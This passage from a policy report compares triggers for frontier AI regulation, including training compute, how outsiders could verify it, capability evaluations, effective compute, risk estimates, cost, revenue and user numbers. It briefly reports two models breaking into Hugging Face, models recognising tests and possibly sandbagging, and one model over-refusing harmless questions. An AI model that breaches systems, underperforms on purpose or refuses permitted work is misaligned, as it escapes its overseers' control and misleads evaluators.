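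Suppose an analyst knows that the invented developer has a cluster of 16,000 H100s, and guesses from its announcements that pre-training took between 12 and 20 days. The analyst doesn't know the utilisation, so assumes Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 per cent. The estimate then runs from 4.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes both the correct figure, 9.0 × 10^24, and the EU threshold, so the analyst can't tell whether the model is over the threshold. If the analyst is also unsure of the number of chips, the range is wider.

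Post-training and synthetic data make the problem worse because they often leave no public trace. An analyst who leaves them out will tend to underestimate the total and, in the case of the invented model, would miss the operations that put it over the threshold.

More is publicly known about who owns AI chips than about what developers do with them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it searched only for the largest sites. Even if outsiders know that a company owns a million chips, they can infer little about any one model, because the company may be training several and serving millions of users at the same time.

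Satellite images can reveal a data centre that its owner hasn't announced. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because facilities of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. Their estimate rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that much larger facilities might go undetected if their owners deliberately hide them.

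At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days and the US threshold of 10^26 in a little under ten months. A site with 1,000 H100s would also take a little under ten months to reach the EU threshold, and its cooling equipment looks much like that of an ordinary commercial building. Satellites are therefore better suited to finding runs above 10^26 operations than runs just above 10^25.

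### Physical signals from the hardware

Computation uses electricity, so an outsider could estimate the amount of computation from a power meter without reading the developer's code. Data centres already have such meters. Ansari considers them good enough for coarse detection, but power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. As of April 2026, no one had published a study of how often this kind of monitoring would raise a false alarm.

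An experiment later in 2026 tested whether physical signals could give an actual operation count. It followed the test on a small Nvidia computer described earlier, and used a machine with two V100s, an older data-centre chip. The experimenter measured the chips' power draw, how often their memory was active, and how much data passed between them. The estimate came from a formula of this form:

C ≈ (E − M − L − P × t) / e

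E is the energy the chips used beyond what they use when idle. M is the energy spent moving data to and from memory, and L is the energy spent moving it between the chips. P is a fixed overhead in watts, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Subtracting M, L and P × t from E leaves roughly the energy spent on arithmetic, and dividing that by e, the energy per operation, gives the number of operations.

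The experimenter had to find these energy costs by running workloads whose operation counts were already known. The 88 configurations differed in features such as model width and depth, and each ran ten times. The experimenter fitted the formula to two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The median error on the held-out workloads was 15.1 per cent.

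Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9 per cent, so including the memory and interconnect readings had made this simple formula slightly less accurate. A small neural network, which could detect more complicated patterns in the signals, reduced the median error to 10.4 per cent. This is well within the 30 per cent that the European Commission tolerates in a developer's own estimate, but about half of the network's errors were larger than 10.4 per cent.

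The conditions were also much easier than those in a real data centre. The experimenter trained small models on random tokens, using two identical chips instead of tens of thousands, and could calibrate the formula on the same machine. The errors grew when the experimenter designed workloads to mislead the estimator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, likewise found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, although additional checks that depend on cooperation could tighten that limit greatly.

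These errors matter more the closer a model is to the threshold. The invented model's total is 1.10 × 10^25, so an estimate 10.4 per cent too low would be 9.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. An inspector with that estimate could say that the model was close to the threshold, but would need the developer's logs to determine whether the model had crossed it.

For a model ten times larger, at 1.10 × 10^26, the same error gives 9.9 × 10^25, which is still almost ten times the EU threshold. An estimate would have to miss more than 90 per cent of the computation to put the model below that threshold, so even the analyst's rough range from public information would be accurate enough. But the American threshold, which applies in California, is 10^26, and the 9.9 × 10^25 estimate would wrongly put the model below it.

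Outside estimates can therefore help catch a developer that declares a small fraction of the compute it used, but they are too rough to settle a dispute over a difference of 10 or 20 per cent.

### Reporting built into chips

Counting operations inside the chip would avoid having to estimate them from energy use. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, memory use and data traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults and improve performance, and the chip's owner controls the software that reads them. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest option and the weakest against a dishonest owner. It might be enough for a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

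A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would monitor the instructions and data going in and out, keep a count, and erase its secret keys if someone tried to open the enclosure. A regulator could then trust a signed report from the processor without having to trust the chip's owner. Nobody has shown how much this would slow the chip down.

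Ansari cites estimates that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, regulators could have begun relying on it between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips without it would remain in use.

Even a perfect counter on each chip wouldn't produce the legal figure, because it would also count operations that the European Commission's rules leave out. If the invented developer did all its work on chips with such counters, they would record the 1.10 × 10^25 operations that count under the rules, another 5.0 × 10^24 for experiments and discarded versions, and up to 3.0 × 10^24 for recomputed activations. The total could reach 1.9 × 10^25, about 70 per cent above the legal figure. The regulator would still need the developer's logs to determine which operations belonged to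 which activity.

Reporting built into chips also raises concerns about confidentiality and government control. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which lists verifying computing workloads as an unsolved problem, stresses that any scheme would have to protect users' data and developers' trade secrets. It warns that some versions could give governments far-reaching control over AI chips, and suggests limiting reporting to data that the chips' owner sends voluntarily. A voluntary system would help developers prove that their figures are accurate, but a dishonest developer could opt out.

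### Do regulators check declared figures?

Ansari found that the EU AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all lacked an independent technical way to check whether reported compute was accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. California's SB 53, which Ansari didn't examine, also relies on developers' own figures.

The EU has gained more power to investigate since Ansari's paper. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover. It can also demand technical documents and order a company to correct a violation, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 高, 2026). The Commission could use these powers to obtain training logs and compare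 the two methods of calculation. The AI Act allows such an investigation but doesn't require one for every declared total.

The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size might audit a few training runs closely, but it would have to choose them carefully.

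The Commission also has to learn of a possible violation before it can investigate. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Gao reports that the Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. An engineer who knows that a developer left a training run out of its declared compute total could report it there, without access to power meters or satellite images.

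## Would testing the model's capabilities or risk be a better trigger?

Training compute, even when fully audited, measures only how much arithmetic went into a model. Legislators care about what the model can do and what harm might follow. Three alternatives come closer to measuring this: capability evaluations; effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms; and risk estimates, which assign a probability to a particular harm. Heim and Koessler accept that all three are better proxies for risk than training compute, but much harder to measure.

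Evaluations could catch models that a compute count misses, such as one distilled from another model or one that gained a lot from a little reinforcement learning. A tester could find out what either model can do, regardless of how much compute its training used.

Tests can also distinguish one danger from another. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with a system card, a developer's report on its safety tests. According to the system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its lower "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A regulator could use those findings to match duties to dangers, whereas a compute total for each model would not show this difference between them.

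### Why one model gets many scores

An evaluation measures a model together with its harness, the software that sets the model's tools, its memory between requests and how it manages its context (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, adapted to each provider's software, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

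*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent with the standard harness. A law with a 75 per cent threshold would cover Astra if it were tested with the adapted harness. If both models were tested with the standard harness, the law would cover Fable and exempt Astra.

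The table gives the scores of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,300) | 98.4% ($18,100) |
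| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

A single model's scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, so testers can't assume that more effort always raises the score. Price isn't the main obstacle, at least for this benchmark, since all twelve runs together cost about $359,000, roughly half a per cent of the estimated $70 million for a training run of 10^26 operations.

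Test results can also depend on the tools a model is given. In another set-up, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. A law based on evaluations would have to specify which tools testers must provide, just as a compute threshold must specify which operations count.

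Small changes to a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts and the other three in 11 of 324.

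The scoring rule can change the result as much as the questions do. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent. If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the figure would be 0.97^16, or 61 per cent. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time.

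A weaker model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had a 69 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on a single try, 84 per cent if one success in four tries was enough, and 53 per cent if all four tries had to succeed. The right measure depends on the danger, because a criminal who can recognise a working cyberattack needs only one success, while a hospital that relies on a model's advice needs it to be right every time.

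Developers mostly define their thresholds for dangerous abilities in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level in cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Competent assessors could disagree about how many systems count as "many". A regulator could replace the description with a score on a set of hacking tasks, but that score would itself be a proxy for the ability that OpenAI describes.

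### What a low score leaves open

A high score on a sound test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. For example, at low effort, GPT-6 Astra seemed unable to play most of the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness but scored 98 per cent with the adapted one.

Even with the best set-up, repeated failure only limits how often a model could succeed. Suppose that a model fails a dangerous task in 100 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 3 per cent, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be

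(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05

so the testers couldn't confidently rule out a rate of nearly 3 per cent. At that rate, someone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Safeguards can also hide an ability. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused enough of their harmless questions to lower its score on the strictest measure from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent. A well-guarded model might refuse almost everything in a test of weapons knowledge, so testers need a version without safeguards to learn what someone could get from a stolen copy.

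A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz worries that such a model might deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging), and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's results on one group of biological tests fell slightly. The drop could have many causes, and Mowshowitz doesn't claim that sandbagging explains it. But the possibility of sandbagging makes any low score less reliable. Training compute avoids this problem because a model can't change how many operations its developer used to train it.

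### When testers can start, and who can check them

Testers can evaluate a model only once it is at least partly trained, and they can't tell from a low score halfway through training how much the second half will add. Test results can therefore trigger duties before release, but not a duty to secure the data centre before training begins.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows that evaluations can identify risks before a model's release. The company first announced that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, it confirmed on 1 September 2026 that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. A regulator could use a similar preliminary finding to start preparations and impose the costlier duties only once the result was confirmed.

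Outsiders can verify a score by repeating the test if they have access to the same version of the model, with the same harness and settings. The California expert group also saw this as an advantage. Checking a score can be worthwhile even when the developer is honest. For example, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

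Publishing a test's questions makes the test easier to repeat, but also lets developers train models on them. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. A regulator could keep its own set of questions private, but then developers couldn't run the official test in advance to learn whether the law covered them.

### Could a composite score serve as a legal line?

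Instead of relying on a single test, a law could combine many. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare people who had answered different questions. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (M − B)))

M is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points above the benchmark should score 88 per cent and one 10 points below it 12 per cent. A computer finds the values of M, B and a that best fit all the known results. This makes it possible to estimate a model's capability from whichever benchmarks its testers ran, as *Epoch Capabilities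 Index (ECI)*, a note on the method, explains.

The index was designed to outlast individual benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that leading models usually reach the top of a benchmark's scale within one to three years. ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, and the first perfect score came about eight months later. A statute that named a benchmark and a pass mark could be out of date before its first review.

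The index is also fairly precise. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90 per cent interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Intervals for other leading models from 2024 and 2025 are about three to five points wide. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an interval that wide covers about three or four months of progress. Heim and Koessler would accept a larger error, six months' worth, in a compute total.

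An overall score may not reflect the skills that make a model dangerous. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. An overall threshold of 165 would cover Astra and exempt Fable, even though software skill may matter more than mathematics for cyberattacks. In an analysis that used the index and other measures of progress, Epoch AI said it would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. Strong results in those two fields don't show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

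Composite scores also depend on how the model is set up for testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads another composite, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, only at its maximum effort setting. It ties with its rivals at a score of 62 when the effort is one setting lower.

A fixed legal threshold needs a stable scale, and a composite index doesn't provide one by itself. Because the method scores models and benchmarks together, new results can change older scores. Legislators could freeze the list of benchmarks, but strong models would eventually saturate all of them. Developers could also produce incompatible versions of the index. OpenAI has its own variant, and Anthropic has used the method with a mixture of public and internal benchmarks. Outsiders can't reproduce a score that depends on internal benchmarks.

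A public body could solve some of these problems by choosing the benchmarks, fixing the settings and updating the list on a schedule. A regulator could then reasonably use the score as grounds for examining a model that a compute threshold had missed. The score would still be a poor choice for a threshold written into a statute, because its meaning would change each time the list was updated.

### Effective compute

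Effective compute keeps the operation count and corrects it for better algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

Suppose a new training method needs only a third as much computation as a reference method to reach the same performance. Its multiplier is 3, so a model trained this way with 3 × 10^25 operations counts as 9 × 10^25. Models with equal adjusted totals should then have similar capabilities, even if their developers used different methods.

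Developers have to estimate the multiplier by experiment. They can train a series of small models with each method, plot performance against compute, and measure how much more compute the reference method needs to match the new one. If the reference method takes 3 × 10^21 operations to match a model trained with the new method using 10^21, the multiplier at that size is 3. The ratio may be different for a model thousands of times larger. Checking it directly would take 9 × 10^25 operations with an outdated method and cost tens of millions of dollars.

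The ratio can also depend on what the developer measures. Better training data might triple efficiency on mathematics but barely change it on biology, so the same model could have several multipliers.

The model in the example is just below a threshold of 10^26, but any multiplier above 3.33 would put it over. Estimates for the whole field are much less precise than this test requires. According to the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, Epoch AI's 95 per cent interval for the pace of progress in pre-training efficiency runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If those figures are doubling times, two years of progress would multiply efficiency by anything from 3.2 to 40. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and methods two years newer than the reference could then have an effective compute anywhere from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^27.

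A developer that runs careful experiments on its own methods should be able to improve on this field-wide range. But an outsider checking the result would need those methods, which are trade secrets, and enough computing power to repeat the experiments. The developer also gains from choosing a strong reference method, since that makes the multiplier smaller, so a regulator would have to specify the reference method, the performance measure and the range of model sizes.

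A developer can estimate effective compute before the main training run, which is one clear advantage over evaluations. But it would work better as a confidential estimate alongside the ordinary compute total than as a legal threshold. It also accounts poorly for post-training, because the usual experiments for estimating it compare pre-training methods, while the essay on OpenAI's red line attributes recent leaps in capability mainly to reinforcement learning, reasoning and tool use.

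### Risk estimates

A risk threshold directly specifies how much danger is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a threshold might bar an AI system from raising the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper argues that such limits are in theory the ideal basis for deciding when a developer needs more safeguards, because they make society's concern explicit and make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

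Other industries set numerical limits on risk. US aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Engineers estimate a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing parts many times and combining the results, because such rare failures can't be measured directly. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion. AI developers have no comparable record for most of the steps between a model's answer and a mass-casualty attack. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires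 a biological weapon with its system's help. To detect a change of one in 10,000 from experience alone, researchers would have to follow tens of thousands of comparable releases.

Experts have to fill the gap with judgement, and the errors in their estimates can multiply. Suppose an estimate is the product of four probabilities: that someone attempts an attack, that the model gives useful help, that the person succeeds in making the weapon, and that the weapon works. If each could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3^4, or 81, in either direction. If the estimate were 0.1 per cent, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 8 per cent.

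A risk estimate also depends on more than the model. The same model poses a different risk behind a company's filters than as a free download, and the risk changes if more people want to attack or if defences improve. A developer would have to predict all of this before release. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the developer would also have a reason to favour low estimates. Outsiders could question its assumptions but would have no record to check them against.

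Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which abilities would push risk above that level without extra safeguards, and test models for those abilities. The estimates would still be uncertain, but experts could debate them in public once, rather than rush to produce a new one before each model's release. Risk estimates can thus help regulators write the rules, but they are unsuitable as a first test of which models the rules cover.

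### How much has changed since 2024?

In 2024 Heim and Koessler ruled out evaluations and risk estimates as initial filters, "at least currently", because regulators couldn't measure them easily and early enough. That year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks. By November 2026 OpenAI was classifying new models against several capability thresholds and publishing the results when it released them.

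Testing has improved. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them, and Kelly and colleagues measure consistency separately from peak ability. Epoch AI has started an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026). A rule could now specify the harness, the effort setting, the number of tries and the required consistency, and competent testers who followed it should get similar scores. This answers much of the objection that scores aren't measurable, although someone would still have to update the specification as models and tools changed.

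Forecasting might answer the objection about timing. Developers run scaling experiments before training that predict a model's error, and some of these also predict its test scores. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. The method works best for abilities that small models have to some degree. If every small model fails a task completely, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, and this may well be the case for the most dangerous tasks.

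The recent evidence on forecasting mostly concerns the frontier as a whole. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's index in September 2024. Adding 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning training, gives about 149 for September 2026, well below GPT-6 Astra's 166. A forecaster who hadn't foreseen the change in training methods would have been more than a year behind. Adding 14 points a year gives about 165, but that rate was calculated from what happened, so the close match isn't a successful prediction.

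Predicting a score is also easier than predicting what a model can do outside a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from the index of how long a task models could complete with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. Part of the gap is unsurprising because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but a regulator that relied on the extrapolation would have greatly overestimated what the models could do in practice.

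The objection that a low score can't prove safety is at least as strong as it was in 2024, because newer models are better at recognising tests. A regulator can therefore trust an evaluation that finds a dangerous ability more than one that finds nothing, particularly if the developer chose the test set-up and benefits from a low score. Finding a dangerous ability is a good reason to bring a model under the law or add duties, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

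## Would model size, spending, revenue or number of users be a better trigger?

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, but their results depend heavily on how the tester runs them. Legislators have also considered simpler measures, such as a model's size, its developer's spending or revenue, and its number of users. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists several of these among the criteria that the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold still poses systemic risk. The annex sets a numerical threshold for only one of them, the number of business users, and doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

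### Parameters and training data

A developer can count a model's parameters exactly before training starts, and anyone who downloads an open model can repeat the count. But a law would have to specify which parameters to count. A threshold of 100 billion would cover Qwen3.5-397B if the law counted all its parameters, but not if it counted only the 17 billion active ones. Developers can also prune a model by deleting parameters that contribute little. Heim and Koessler point out that pruning lowers the count without necessarily making the model less capable.

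The number of parameters also does not measure how long the developer trained the model. The Commission's example model with 600 million parameters took more computation to train than its example with 3.8 billion, because the developer trained the smaller model on far more text.

Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator who knows the training compute can roughly infer the number of parameters, because developers aim for the best ratio of parameters to data. The Commission's two examples don't fit this well, since one developer used about 870 tokens per parameter and the other 60,000. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer may train it far longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Still, training compute reflects both parameters and data, while a threshold based on either one alone would ignore the other.

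Dataset size has similar problems. Annex XIII suggests measuring it in tokens, but different developers' software splits the same text into different numbers of tokens. A model can also process the same text more than once during training. The invented model's 15 trillion training tokens could be 15 trillion tokens of text processed once, or 5 trillion processed three times. The training compute is the same either way, but the first dataset is three times as large.

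Data quality may matter more than quantity, and there is no standard way to measure it. Heim and Koessler note that good data can make up for a smaller quantity, and that adding poor data doesn't guarantee a better model. They mention information density and diversity as two aspects of quality. These can conflict. A collection of physics textbooks, for example, is denser than a sample of the web, which is repetitive but covers many more subjects. A single measure of quality would have to weight each aspect, and the right weights depend on what the model is for.

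A regulator would also care about different qualities in a dataset than a developer would. Suppose the invented developer added a billion tokens of detailed lab instructions for working with viruses. The dataset would grow by less than 0.01 per cent and a general quality score would hardly change, but the model might become much more useful to someone making a biological weapon. The developer could train a small model on the data and test it, but that would be a capability evaluation, which would give a different score for each ability.

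### Training cost

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computation cost more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The developer would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

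According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), legislators added the $100 million cost test to SB 1047 because critics expected falling prices to bring more and more developers above 10^26 operations. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, apart from annual adjustments for inflation. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, cited the cost test as evidence that the requirements were "not onerous".

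Using the market price treats companies alike, even though one that owns its chips pays no rent and one with a close cloud partner may get a large discount. Because the bill fixed the price at the start of training, a later price change couldn't alter a model's status halfway through. However, the resulting cost is notional, so an auditor wouldn't find it in the company's accounts.

Take a model ten times as large as the invented one in training compute, at 1.10 × 10^26 operations. If its developer used H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take

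1.10 × 10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 77 million chip-hours

The table multiplies this by three rental prices. Heim and Koessler used $1.80, and the other two prices are assumptions.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Covered by SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $232 million | Yes |
| $1.80 | $139 million | Yes |
| $1.20 | $93 million | No |

The model and the number of operations are the same in every row, so the risk is too. If the price started at $1.80 and compute per dollar doubled every two years, a developer that waited a year would pay about $98 million and fall outside the bill.

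Two competent people could also estimate different costs from the same hourly chip price if they assumed different chip speeds. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations implies that each chip performs about 7.1 × 10^14 operations a second, 80 per cent more than in this example. An H100 could reach that speed with 8-bit numbers. At that speed and $1.80 an hour, the run would cost $77 million instead of $139 million, and the bill wouldn't cover it. A developer could also come under the bill by using its chips less efficiently. At $1.20 an hour, a fall in utilisation from 40 to 35 per cent would raise the cost from $93 million to $106 million.

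If chips run at 40 per cent utilisation and cost more than about $1.42 an hour each, every training run of more than 10^26 operations costs over $100 million, so the cost test excludes none of them. At half that price, only runs above 2 × 10^26 operations would meet the test. In effect, the cost test would have raised the compute threshold automatically as chips became cheaper. This protects smaller developers, but lower training costs don't make a model safer.

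New York's original RAISE Act covered developers whose computing costs exceeded $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The $100 million threshold measured a company's activity rather than any one model. In March 2026, New York replaced both thresholds with California's revenue test.

### Revenue and research spending

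California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so a developer should know soon after New Year which duties apply. Revenue is also a standard accounting figure that auditors already check. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the test by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

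Revenue has little to do with the danger of a particular model. A supermarket chain can earn $500 million, which is why SB 53 applies the revenue test only to developers that have already crossed its compute threshold. In its annual review, the California Department of Technology must consider whether the definition still applies to "well-resourced" developers, a term that describes whether they can afford to comply rather than whether their models are dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

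A revenue test can miss a new company with a powerful model. A start-up might raise $2 billion, earn $40 million in 2026, and release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, the heavier duties would begin in 2028, perhaps two years after the model's release. The legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and that California may then need more legislation.

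A trigger based on research spending would cover that start-up sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration.

The total is harder to calculate than revenue. A company that uses the same chips or engineers for research and for serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two. The sample wording also counts only research aimed at models with abilities comparable to or beyond "typical human cognition", which is very open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest counting only spending on compute as an alternative. That would be simpler, though companies would still have to separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers.

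### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that a law on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. They begin by arguing that training compute is a weak proxy. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many larger models at programming and mathematics, but SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. A law that applied to OpenAI as a company would have applied regardless of how much compute o1-mini used.

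They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination. For example, a highly capable model might lack knowledge about making biological weapons that a weaker model from the same developer has. Testing each model separately could miss what someone could do with both.

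Ball and Ramakrishnan draw an analogy with how the United States regulates drugs and banks. A pill usually can't become more dangerous because of something the drug company does after shipping it, but a financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. They think an AI service resembles the financial product, because its safety depends on continued monitoring and on the developer's other systems.

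A company test would also avoid some of the disputes over what counts as a new model. If Ai2 had been a covered developer, its three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 wouldn't have affected its legal status. A covered company could report any dangerous abilities it had found at regular intervals, and major decisions as they happened, instead of filing a report for each new model. The company and the regulator would still have to agree on which abilities and decisions mattered.

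A company could try to evade a spending test by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They also expect any such attempt to be easy to spot because so few companies will be at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their count).

They accept that a company test may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading developers, and say they have no "very good answer" for regulating the rest. This weakens their o1-mini example. A company test would have covered that model because OpenAI made it, but would miss an identical model from a firm that spent $50 million a year. The case for regulating companies is strongest for duties that concern the company itself, such as protecting its secrets and supervising its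 staff, and much weaker for finding every model that needs testing.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill proposed on 23 July 2026, would set different requirements for developers of different sizes.

### Number of users

Under Annex XIII, the European Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex also lists registered end users but sets no minimum number.

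User numbers are a good guide to how many people a fault could affect. If a model's bad advice seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, a service with 10,000 users would expect one such case every ten years, while one with 100 million users would expect 1,000 a year. They also affect the chance that somebody misuses the model. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, the chance of having at least one such person among N users is

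1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

If one user in a million is an attacker, the chance of having at least one attacker is about 1 per cent with 10,000 users and 63 per cent with a million. Beyond a few million users the chance is close to 100 per cent, so further growth barely raises it. The damage an attacker could do depends on the model's abilities. Heim and Koessler add that user numbers may not track the danger from a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, or from one that somebody steals before release.

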